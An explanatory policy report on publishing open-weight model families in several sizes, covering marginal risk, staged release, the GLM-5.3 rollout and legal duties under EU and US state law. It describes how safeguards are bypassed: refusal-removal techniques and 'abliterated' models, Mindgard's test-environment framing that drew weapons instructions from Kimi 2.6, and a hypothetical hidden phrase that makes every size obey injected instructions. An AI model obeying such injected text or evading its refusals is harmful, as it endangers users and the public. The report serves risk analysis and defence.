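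The 200B's marginal-risk result could also change even if the model stayed the same. If a rival published an open model scoring 57, the 200B would lead by only 1 point and pass. Once the 200B was public, the baseline would rise to 58. A next-generation 40B model could then score 57 and appear to add no risk, although it would score 8 points higher than the current 40B. Publishing a developer's largest model therefore makes it easier for every later small model to pass, including those from other developers.

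The table compares each size with the best open model on any hardware. As with gpt-oss-20b, a small model may look less harmless when compared only with models that run on a laptop. If the best of those scores 30, the 12B adds 11 points. Thinking Machines considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to access and decided that it wouldn't, since people can already download models at least as strong. But many people who can download a model can't run it. Meta says it may consider costs and access to computing power when it assesses misuse. Neither company requires a separate comparison of each size with models that run on the same hardware, which would show the 12B's 11-point increase.

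## Is it safer to publish the sizes in stages or all at once?

If a family's largest model can do something dangerous that no public model can, it is usually safest to give defenders and testers access to that model before anyone can download it. Publishing the smaller sizes first is a weaker precaution, because people then prepare for a less capable model than the one that worries the developer. If thorough tests find no new danger in any size, there is little safety reason to publish the sizes in stages.

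### Does staging by size do what it promises?

The argument for publishing the smallest model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, has three premises:

1. Smaller models reveal problems that the larger ones will have.
2. The delay gives defenders time to prepare.
3. The developer can still cancel the larger sizes.

Publishing the small models first reveals some problems early. If the developer trained every size to refuse in the same way, users of the smallest may find a way around the refusals that also works on the largest model, and the developer can fix the weakness before publishing that model. Dangerous abilities in the largest model are harder to foresee because the smallest may not have them.

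Long tasks make it harder to judge a large model's risks from the release of a small one. Suppose an attack takes 30 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. A small model that gets each step right 80% of the time would complete about one attack in 800 (0.8³⁰ ≈ 0.001). A large model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete about one in five (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). The public could use the small model for months without a successful attack, and the developer would learn almost nothing about the large one. Real models can notice mistakes and try again, so the gap is probably smaller, but small differences in reliability still add up over a long task.

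Z.ai had a surprise of this kind with a model of the same size. It published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, according to CAISI, and then trained the same base model further to make GLM-5.3. In the model card for GLM-5.3, Z.ai says that hacking ability grew "faster than we expected" during this training. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets in attacking hardened software, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Two months of public use of GLM-5.2 had not prepared the company for this. A smaller model given the same new training might have provided better warning, so the case doesn't settle whether releasing in stages is safer.

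The second premise depends on which models defenders can use. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes how the Firefox team used two of Anthropic's models to search the browser for security flaws. The work with Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. Firefox 150 then included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that the team found with an early version of the stronger Mythos Preview. The two searches may have differed in effort and in what the team counted, so the stronger model isn't necessarily twelve times better. But a team that had only the weaker model during a delay would have missed a lot of what attackers could find with the stronger one. If nobody looks for flaws and fixes them during a delay, the delay only postpones the harm.

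Competitors can also make a delay pointless. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. GPT-2's sizes came out over nine months. If a developer followed that schedule today, a competitor would probably release an equally good open model well before the largest size came out, even if that size matched the best closed models.

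But the developer has to check whether rivals have caught up in the dangerous ability itself, since general scores can mislead. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Moonshot's open Kimi K3 tied with GLM-5.3 on a general index, at 60 points each. In Z.ai's own tests, Kimi K3 was also close to GLM-5.3 on CyberGym (80.0% against 84.5%), but it scored far lower on ExploitBench (32.2 against 54.4). Holding GLM-5.3 back could therefore do little to limit access to models that find flaws, but it did keep a clearly better tool for exploiting them off the market.

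The third premise is true in principle, but OpenAI's reviews never blocked a size of GPT-2, and a developer that has promised a release date will find it embarrassing to cancel. The right to stop is much more useful if the developer has decided beforehand which findings would make it stop.

Since these conditions must all hold, their probabilities multiply. As an invented example, suppose private tests missed a serious problem in a large model. There is a 30% chance that the public versions of the smaller models reveal it, a 50% chance that the developer then cancels the release, and a 50% chance that no rival publishes an equal model anyway. The staged release then prevents the harm 7.5% of the time. If outsiders could use the large model before its release, the chance of revealing the problem might be 80%, and the chance of preventing the harm would rise to 20%. These figures leave out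 what defenders gain from preparing, which is another reason to let them use the large model early.

### The case for publishing every size together

Researchers learn a lot from comparing models that differ only in size. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built the Pythia family for this purpose and described it in 2023. Pythia has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and EleutherAI published 154 saved copies of each from different points in training. It trained all eight on the same text in the same order, so if a large Pythia model does something that a small one doesn't, researchers can rule out many explanations other than size.

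One of the group's findings also counts against relying on small models for early warning. Partway through training, the models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to do better on tasks whose key terms appeared often in the training text. This pattern was largely absent in the smaller models, so someone who had only those could easily have missed it.

Pythia is a good argument for eventually publishing every size, but a weaker one for publishing them all on the same day. A researcher who waits three weeks for the largest model loses little, but one who waits nine months loses much more. If the developer never publishes the largest size, outside researchers can't compare the full range of sizes.

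A simultaneous release also lets users pick the smallest model that meets their needs. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash within days of each other, and by 2 September people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the large model 94,403 times, according to noze. The large model's hardware requirements are one likely reason. KIberblick, a German site for IT workers, lists the smallest compressed copy of GLM-5.3 at 217 GB and considers Flash the more interesting release for most teams.

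Outside testers benefit too, because they can check whether the smaller models are less dangerous. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, points out that Flash has a different base model from GLM-5.3 and accepts images and video. A test of one is therefore poor evidence about the other.

Anthropic tested both GLM-5.3 and the smaller Flash. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Flash combined known browser flaws into a working attack with little human help. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in showing that open ones are risky, but the result is a good reason not to assume that the smaller model in a family is harmless.

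However, a developer can give testers every size in confidence some weeks before the public release, while it can still act on what they find. If it skips this step and publishes every size on the same day, any problem it has missed becomes permanent in all of them at once, so the safety of a simultaneous release depends on the testing beforehand.

### Opening one model step by step

Thinking Machines proposes staging access to a model instead. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes what different groups could do at each step:

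- **Selected defenders** use the model through an API to find weaknesses and fix them before attackers get the same tool. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for a small group of organisations.
- **Vetted defenders** fine-tune the model on the developer's servers to build protective tools. Thinking Machines gives the example of the team that won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, an American government contest, with a model it had fine-tuned to find and repair software flaws.
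- **Vetted safety researchers** get "white-box" access, which means they can examine and alter the model's internal workings. They can then measure the worst it could do under controlled conditions.
- **The public** uses a monitored version, so the developer can see what kinds of misuse people attempt while it can still respond.
- **Everyone** can download the weights, if the evidence from the earlier steps supports it.

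Hosted fine-tuning lets customers train the model on their own data and choose how the training works. The weights stay on the provider's computers, so the provider keeps the controls it has over an ordinary API.

Thinking Machines says hosted fine-tuning captures most of the benefits of openness. It acknowledges that a malicious customer could do more harm with it than with an ordinary API, though less than with the weights. The company sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to favor this step. Hosted fine-tuning also doesn't help people who need to run the model on their own machines.

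White-box access for a few vetted researchers is also a limited substitute for open weights. Researchers have learned that carefully constructed strings of text can get past a model's refusals, that removing a single pattern from its internal activity can stop it from refusing, and that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Thinking Machines concedes that researchers learned this only because they could study open weights directly. A vetting scheme that admits only well-known institutions could easily exclude the people who would find the next weakness.

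Tse and colleagues add another option between hosted access and full release, which is to let approved users download the weights. This would suit researchers who need their own copy, but it is the riskiest of the restricted options because any one user could leak the file.

Thinking Machines recognises that each step of its plan gives access to more potential attackers as well as more defenders, who learn by using capable models. The steps also have to be fast enough that what defenders learn is still useful, because better models keep arriving. The company therefore doesn't treat the release of open weights as automatic. A model could stay at an earlier step for a long time and move on once the outside world is better prepared.

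### GLM-5.3: two weeks between the announcement and the weights

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is the best available example of staged access to an open-weight model. On 14 August 2026 the company announced the model and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after finishing its security assessments and strengthening its safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that a select group of launch partners would get access first, and that Z.ai would then widen access "through a consistent and responsible process". Axios described them as security partners working in controlled environments, but neither report names them.

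Z.ai also announced an "Open Source Shield" programme, under which it would audit selected open-source projects, give their maintainers access to a model for defensive work and add code-auditing functions to its own programming software. The company said that its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, in software including the Linux kernel. That work was valuable if the maintainers could fix the flaws, but Z.ai did it before the two-week delay began, so it isn't evidence that the delay helped.

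By the time of the announcement, Z.ai had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and built systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. It said it would offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users, through a "trusted access" programme. Only the training stays with a downloaded copy, and Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over what people did with the weights.

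According to Tse and colleagues' framework, which Z.ai helped to write, vetted security partners evaluated the model first, broader access and the API followed, and Z.ai published the weights only when safety evaluations and release preparations were complete. The framework's source for this is the statement of 14 August, which could only describe Z.ai's plans, so it isn't evidence of what the evaluations found.

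Paying customers could use the model before the weights came out. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists prices for Z.ai's subscriptions and API and describes the weights as still to come. On 17 August, before the weights were released, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models nearly as good at hacking as the best available would probably make attacks much more common. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but the warning at least gave Z.ai a public argument to answer before it released the weights, which it couldn't undo.

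The release date of the larger model's weights is uncertain. noze reports that Z.ai published them on 25 August, three days early, while KIberblick gives 28 August. The later date seems more likely, because *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the Flash weights came out before the larger model's, and IntuitionLabs dates Flash to 26 August and KIberblick to 27 August.

The clearest change visible to outsiders is the licence. GLM-5.2 had the permissive MIT licence, as Flash does. The licence for GLM-5.3 is nearly the same, but it requires companies to pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use if they sell access to the model and, with their affiliates, have more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months. This gives Z.ai some influence over the largest cloud companies, but none over small hosts with poor security or criminals, who won't apply for a review.

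It is much harder to tell whether Z.ai changed the model itself. The model card doesn't describe what the review found or what the company fixed. Its main hacking scores are identical to those Z.ai gave on 14 August, so either Z.ai copied the old results into the card or the review didn't change these abilities. KIberblick reasonably concludes that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved.

Later tests suggest that a determined user could quickly overcome any extra safety training. Anthropic got around the model's refusals with fairly simple techniques, according to Kumari. The company also made an altered copy that refused less and could still do most ordinary tasks.

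Still, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed open weights for safety reasons before. Wagner isn't a neutral observer, because Concordia wrote its framework with Z.ai. But the precedent could matter if other companies follow it, and it would matter more if Z.ai published what its partners found.

### What the published model could do

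In an October 2026 study by Epoch AI, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into exploits before users had the updates, which gives some idea of the capabilities Z.ai had released. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) describes how the researchers gave the model a version of a browser and the public changes to its code since then. Without help, the model had to work out which changes were security fixes and build an attack from them.

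It broke into six Firefox releases, which came out between 17 September and 26 October. It failed to break into Chrome, although the researchers spent about $100,000 trying. They warn that this doesn't prove Chrome is safe from better models.

The Firefox attacks also relied on a flaw that wasn't public, and the model found it afresh each time. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, after the researchers reported it. Mozilla had searched Firefox with Mythos Preview months earlier, so either the flaw was newer than that search or the search missed it. Early access to a strong model evidently doesn't leave software free of serious flaws, even when a skilled team uses it well.

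The study also shows that any delay offers only limited protection. Defenders can use the time to work through existing flaws, but developers keep publishing new fixes, and attackers can use each one as a clue to the flaw until users install the update. The first Firefox release in the study came about three weeks after the GLM-5.3 weights. A two-month delay would have protected users from this model for most of the study period, but the same problem would have started afterwards. Epoch AI therefore urges software makers to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

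Early access can briefly increase the danger. If partners publish hundreds of fixes just before the weights come out, attackers get the fixes and a model that can exploit the flaws they reveal at nearly the same time. It would be safer to release the weights once most users have installed the updates than on a fixed date.

### The three orders compared

| | Sizes in stages, smallest first | All sizes at once | Staged access to the largest model |
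|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer can learn before the largest weights are public | How people use and misuse weaker models | Only what private testers find | How defenders and customers use the model it may publish |
| What it can still stop after the first step | The larger sizes | Nothing | Wider access and the release of the weights |
| What it can reverse | Nothing it has published | Nothing | Hosted access, until the weights are public |
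| What outsiders can do in the meantime | Study and adapt the small models | Compare and adapt every size | Prepare with the strongest model, if the developer admits them |
| Main weakness | The small models may lack the dangerous ability | Any missed problem is permanent in every size | The steps achieve little if partners are few, slow or silent |

A developer can schedule each size's release separately. If every size is well below the danger threshold and no better at dangerous tasks than existing open models, the developer can publish them all at once, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If only the largest has a new ability, the developer can publish the smaller ones after testing them and widen access to the largest in stages.

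The smaller models may need the same treatment if they are nearly as capable as the largest in the dangerous field. Z.ai announced its safety delay for GLM-5.3, but most people downloaded Flash. Flash did have a trial of sorts, because Z.ai had offered it anonymously on OpenRouter under the name Ox Alpha. This let the company see how people used the model before publishing the weights, but outside security researchers who found a flaw wouldn't have known whom to tell.

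## Who is legally responsible for each size, and for modified copies?

The developer that first releases a model has most of the legal duties for it. In the EU, California and New York, those duties depend on how much computing power the developer used to train the model, so two sizes in the same model family can come under very different rules. Someone who modifies a published model rarely takes on any of these duties, even if the change makes the model more dangerous.

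### How compute thresholds divide a family

For a dense model, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute, the number of operations that its training took:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token of training text, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model uses only its active parameters for each token, so counting all its parameters would greatly overestimate the computation.

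Meta trained each size of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the 8B model took about 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10²³, floating-point operations.

| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated training compute | 7.2 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| EU mark for general-purpose models, 10²³ | Above | Above | Above |
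| EU mark for systemic risk, 10²⁵ | Below | Below | Above |
| California and New York, 10²⁶ | Below | Below | Below |

The upper EU mark comes from the AI Act (2024). The lower one comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission applies the Act. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission first proposed 10²² as the lower mark, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the guidelines with an earlier draft. That mark would have covered many more small models.

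All three Llama sizes count as general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of such a model must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer outside the EU also needs a representative in the EU.

Only the 405B model crosses the second mark, above which regulators presume that a model is among the most advanced and could cause harm on a large scale. Its developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks, run adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. (The last duty means little once anyone can download the weights.)

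A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than its compute suggests, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a model trained with less compute if it is capable enough. The developer can't avoid the rules by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission assesses the risk before safeguards are applied.

These thresholds track model size only indirectly, because training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. One example in the guidelines is a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which match the published figures for Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B. Its training compute is 1.3 × 10²³ floating-point operations, above the lower threshold. Another example has 3.8 billion parameters but only 3.3 trillion tokens, and stays below that threshold at 7.5 × 10²². Llama 70B would have crossed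 the upper threshold if Meta had trained it on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss-120b. Using the Commission's example figures for an H100 (989 trillion operations per second, at half utilization), that is about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Even at full utilization it would be 7.5 × 10²⁴, so neither gpt-oss model reaches the upper threshold unless OpenAI used much more compute to generate private training data. OpenAI fine-tuned one of these models to find out how much harm it could do, but EU law probably doesn't require that test for it.

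### Do the sizes count as separate models?

The Commission considers a model to begin with its large pre-training run, the main training that gives it its general abilities. It counts everything the same developer makes from that run as part of the same model. Google DeepMind's rule is similar.

By this test, the three Llama 3.1 sizes are separate models, because Meta trained each one separately. A developer's quantized copy is the same model as the original, and the pruned Ministral 3 models seem to count as the same model as their larger parent model.

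Distilled models are harder to classify, and the guidelines don't settle how to treat them. A student trained from scratch on a teacher's outputs has arguably had its own large pre-training run, so it could count as a separate model. But the Commission lists distillation among the techniques a developer may use while developing a single model, so it could instead treat the student as a later stage of the teacher.

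Several duties apply to each model separately. The developer needs documentation for every model and a separate, continuing risk assessment for each one trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. It can write one copyright policy for all its models and reuse some safeguards across them. The guidelines don't specify whether it may combine several risk assessments in one report. This wouldn't matter for Llama 3.1, since only one size needs a risk assessment. It would matter more often with longer training, because at 36 trillion tokens every dense model above about 46 billion parameters exceeds the threshold.

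Developers can show that they comply by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which includes a commitment to assign responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles that a company must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The company must describe the arrangement in its safety framework and give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. A developer with several model sizes would do well to name a risk owner for each, since otherwise everyone is likely to focus on the largest.

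### Does the teacher's compute count?

Mostly it doesn't. For the 10²³ mark, the Commission counts only the computing that directly adjusts the model's own parameters. For the 10²⁵ mark it counts more, under three rules:

- The developer can leave out the computing that trained a teacher model.
- It has to include the computing that the teacher used to write training text, unless the text is public.
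- If the new model starts from existing weights, it has to include the computing that trained those weights.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says that distilled and quantized versions must both count the original model's compute. This is right for quantized copies, which reuse the original's weights, but for distilled models the Commission explicitly excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

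The rules can classify two very similar models differently. Suppose a developer has a 405B model like Llama's and wants an 8B one. The developer could train the small model in the ordinary way, train it on 3 trillion tokens of private text generated by the large model, or prune the large model to 8B and train it on the same text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the 405B model would need about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations to generate 3 trillion tokens.

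| How the developer makes the 8B model | What counts towards 10²⁵ | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on 15 trillion tokens | Its own training | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Distillation on 3 trillion tokens | Its own training and the teacher's writing | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Pruning, then the same distillation | The same, and the training of the 405B model | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |

The third model would fall under the strictest rules and the second would not, though both have 8 billion parameters and learned from the same teacher model. The guidelines don't mention pruning, but a pruned model starts from existing weights. The developer could still argue that an 8B model isn't among the most advanced models, and would probably win.

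The second rule also has an odd effect. If the teacher model generated 15 trillion tokens of training text, that alone would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations and put the 8B student model over the threshold. The developer could bring the student back under the threshold by publishing the text.

Excluding the teacher's training compute puts some distilled models below the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, so the rules for general-purpose models do not apply to them. The Apertus project used a total of 4.4 × 10²² FLOP to make its three students, including running the teacher, so none of them reaches the threshold. All three would exceed it if the training of the 8B teacher counted.

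Leaving out the teacher model's compute makes practical sense because a developer often distils from someone else's model and may not know how much compute was used to train it. But distillation transfers a lot of ability from large models to small ones, so counting only the student's compute leaves out most of the compute that produced that ability.

New York's legislature tried to regulate distilled models and then gave up. The original version of the state's law on advanced models, the RAISE Act, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and models distilled from them if the distilled model cost more than $5 million to train. The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered a distilled model only if its abilities were also similar or equivalent to those of the original model.

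Assuming an H100 costs $3 an hour, $5 million buys about 1.7 million hours. That is a little less than OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b and several times what it used for gpt-oss-20b. The rule would therefore have covered large distilled models but not the ones that fit on a laptop.

New York's final law has no rule on distillation. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it copies its definition of a covered model almost word for word from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. A model is covered if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A developer could distil a 30B model from one above that threshold, and only the larger model would need a safety report.

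The legislature also dropped a requirement that would have been relevant to open-weight models. The original act required developers to describe how they test whether others could modify a model or use it to create another dangerous one. The final version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), doesn't include this in its list of topics.

### When the open-source exemptions end

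The EU exempts developers of some open models from three duties: keeping technical documentation for regulators, providing documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing an EU representative. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the model's training data. To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying.

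The exemptions stop applying once a model counts as a systemic risk. If Meta had released all of Llama 3.1 under the Apache 2.0 licence, the 8B and 70B models would have qualified for them, but the 405B model would not.

They also depend on the licence, and developers don't always use the same one for every size. A licence fails if it allows only research, forbids redistribution, requires a separate agreement for certain commercial uses, or adds conditions once a product has a certain number of users. Mistral's small Ministral 3 models should qualify because they are under Apache 2.0. Mistral Medium 3.5 probably doesn't, because its terms depend on the user's revenue. Kimi K3 seems clearly to fail, because Moonshot requires companies to sign an agreement before hosting it.

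Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 is harder to judge. It requires a security review from companies that sell access to the model and have more than $10 billion in revenue. The Commission accepts licence terms that restrict use for safety reasons if they are proportionate and based on objective criteria. A security review seems like such a term. But a revenue threshold is a strange way to identify risky hosts, and it resembles the commercial conditions that the Commission rejects.

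A developer can sell optional services around a model without losing the exemption for weights that people can download for free. For example, Alibaba can charge for its API, and Thinking Machines can charge for fine-tuning on Tinker.

Because of the exemptions, companies that build products get less documentation for the small open models, which are the ones most people download. The developer must publish the model's capabilities and limitations, but it doesn't have to provide the fuller documentation on training and testing required of other developers.

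### What regulators can do in late 2026

The Commission's AI Office has had its full powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, require safeguards or a recall, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall wouldn't reach copies that people have already downloaded. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published in November, confirms that the power to fine is in force. National authorities deal with most other AI products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

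The EU AI Act gives developers until 2 August 2027 to comply for general-purpose models that they put on the market before 2 August 2025. These include Llama 3.1, Llama 4 and the first Qwen3 models. The grace period doesn't cover gpt-oss, which OpenAI released on 5 August 2025.

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's follows a year later. Both apply mainly to companies that, together with their affiliates, earn more than $500 million a year. These companies must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments and of how far outsiders were involved. A smaller company that trains such a model only has to publish basic facts about it. Fines can reach $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York.

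Neither law bars a company from releasing a model on the grounds that it is too dangerous. New York's original act barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the legislature also removed that provision. The remaining condition is a formal one, that a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee towards the regulator's costs before deploying a model covered by the act in New York. Cooley adds that the White House was urging Congress in March to override state AI laws.

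New York's law lets developers disregard the risk from information that people can already find in much the same form, unless the source is another general-purpose AI model. A company therefore can't use the marginal-risk argument to dismiss what its model reveals about weapons just because a rival's open model reveals it too. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied on comparisons with other open models when they released theirs, though their models are probably too small for the law to cover.

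### Who is responsible for a modified copy?

The company that first puts a model on the EU market is its "provider", the legal term for whoever has the developer's duties. It remains the provider when it uploads the weights to someone else's site, so Hugging Face isn't the provider of the models it stores for other companies. A cloud company that sells access to weights already on the market doesn't seem to become the provider either.

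Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because that is hard to judge, the Commission suggests a numerical test:

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original

A modifier who exceeds this threshold must document the changes and the new training data. If the original model posed a systemic risk, the modifier also takes on all the safety duties for the new version.

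For Llama 3.1 8B, a third of the original compute is 2.4 × 10²³ operations, and for the 405B it is 1.2 × 10²⁵. In both cases the modifier would have to train the whole model on 5 trillion more tokens, because compute per token rises in proportion to model size. The Commission chose a relative test so as not to discourage people from modifying small models. It acknowledges that few modifications reach that threshold today.

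If the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. For a 70B model like Llama's, this lowers the threshold from 5 trillion tokens to about 80 billion. A developer that publishes its token count therefore considerably reduces legal uncertainty for people who adapt its model.

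The test works well for heavy retraining but badly for the changes that worry safety researchers most. Removing a model's refusals can take only a few training examples or a small edit to the weights, and quantizing takes no training. Both fall far below the threshold of a third of the original compute. Yet a copy of a strong model without its refusals may well pose a different systemic risk from the original, which is one of the criteria meant to make someone a provider. The Commission calls its test only indicative, so it could still treat a person who removes the refusals as a provider. But it would first have to identify that person, and a fine would be hard to enforce against a volunteer using a pseudonym.

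New York's law doesn't fill this gap. It defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The most natural reading is that anyone modifying a model must pass that threshold with their own computing, which would exclude nearly all of them. Cooley still advises companies that fine-tune or retrain large models to check whether they are covered.

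A company that builds a product on a model is responsible for the product. Since August 2026, a company that sells a chatbot has had to tell users that they are talking to a machine. The EU has postponed stricter rules for AI in areas such as recruitment and credit until December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and lifts until August 2028. A company also becomes the provider of the model itself if the developer has clearly excluded use in the EU and the company puts the model into a product there anyway.

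All these rules concern duties towards regulators. The Commission notes that its guidelines don't apply to liability law, so they don't decide who must compensate someone harmed by a modified model. Tse and colleagues write that responsibility for harmful modifications is still unsettled. They want companies that adapt, host or deploy models to set up their own safety procedures, since the original developer's don't cover them.

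### One flaw in four sizes

In the earlier example of a family with 200B, 40B, 12B and 3B models, the developer trained the 200B and the 40B on 15 trillion tokens each, and the 12B and the 3B on 2 trillion tokens generated by the 200B. Six months after the release, a researcher discovers that all four models obey any instructions that follow a certain phrase hidden in a web page or an email. The phrase was in the training data shared by the 200B and the 40B, and the 12B and the 3B learned the behavior from the 200B's output.

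A cloud company now sells access to the 200B model, and a retailer has fine-tuned the 40B to answer customers' questions. A volunteer has published four-bit copies of the 12B, and someone else has removed the refusals from the 3B and put the modified version online.

The developer can correct its own API within hours by filtering out the phrase. Correcting the weights takes longer because the developer has to retrain and test each of the four sizes, and a fix that works on the 200B model may not work on the 3B. The developer can then publish the new versions and take down the old ones, but Tse and colleagues point out that the fix helps only if the people who use the weights adopt it.

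| | Fix | Warn | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its API and the official weights of all four sizes | Everyone, through a public notice | Its own files |
| Cloud company | Its hosted 200B, with a filter or the new weights | Its customers | Its service |
| Retailer | Its 40B, by repeating the fine-tuning on the new weights | Its customers | Its chatbot |
| Volunteer | The four-bit 12B, by converting the new weights | People who visit the download page | The page |
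| Hugging Face | Nothing | Visitors to the pages of affected models | Any page on its site |
| Someone with a copy on a laptop | Their own copy | – | Their own copy |

The retailer has the most work. Its version contains training that the corrected 40B lacks, so the retailer must either fine-tune the corrected 40B or train the flaw out of its own copy, and then retest. Until then, it can filter the phrase from incoming messages. The volunteer only has to rerun a conversion program. The person who stripped the 3B probably won't do anything, and if Hugging Face deletes the page, someone can upload the file under another name.

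The developer should warn the cloud company and the most popular repackagers a few days before publishing, because attackers will also learn about the phrase from a public notice. Three repackaging groups had over a fifth of the downloads of new models in one recent year, so a few messages would reach the suppliers of many users. To find the rest, Hugging Face could look for models that name the family as their base. Researchers can also identify a copy's original model from its weights, but Tse and colleagues warn that people can defeat such methods with some effort.

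EU law would require little of this. The formula gives 1.8 × 10²⁵ for the 200B, so its developer has to assess and reduce the risk throughout the model's life. The 40B, at 3.6 × 10²⁴, and the 12B, at 1.4 × 10²³, are ordinary general-purpose models. If their licence is open, the developer doesn't have to update their documentation. The 3B, at 3.6 × 10²², is probably not covered. But if the Commission regarded the two distilled models as later stages of the 200B, they would come under the strictest rules, while the far more capable 40B would not.

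The developer of the 200B probably wouldn't have to report a serious incident yet. The AI Office applies that duty to actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to property, and to serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model, including cyberattacks and theft of its weights. A researcher has found a weakness, but nobody is known to have used it in an attack. The volunteer and the person who stripped the 3B wouldn't have a provider's duties, since neither used close to a third of the original compute. A developer that wants the flaw fixed in every size has to do much more than the law requires, and rely on other people to do the rest voluntarily.

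### The 2026 dispute over restricting open weights

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the companies admitted that open models carry "real and distinct risks". But they argued that these models let more people find and fix vulnerabilities, and that defenders need models about as good as the ones attackers use.

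Anthropic didn't sign, and days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a post disputing the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. He thought the opposite was "at least as likely", which is a narrower position than wanting a ban.

Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, NVIDIA sells the processors that open models run on, and Google and Microsoft rent computers to people who use open models.

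The letter is partly right about safeguards, because researchers have learned much of what they know about how refusals fail by studying open weights. But Amodei is also partly right, because applying those lessons is harder with open weights. When Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned their accounts and strengthened its safeguards. The developer of an open model can't ban people who use copies run by others, or strengthen the safeguards on those copies.

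CBS News reports that Mindgard, a security company, got around the safeguards of Moonshot's open Kimi 2.6 model by prompting it as if it were running in a test environment. Over a week, the model produced instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard told Moonshot and got no reply. Attackers can also skip this step by downloading a model whose refusals somebody has already removed. A search on Hugging Face for "abliterated", the usual label for such models, brings up more than 8,000.

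The letter and Amodei's reply concern open weights in general. If a government did want to restrict them, the most obvious criteria, the compute thresholds already in law, would be a poor way to choose which models to ban. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 32B on about 18 trillion tokens, using roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a tenth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. In FAR.AI's tests, the two models did almost equally well on questions about computer security. A ban on publishing models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would have blocked Meta's model but allowed Alibaba's, which came out two months later.

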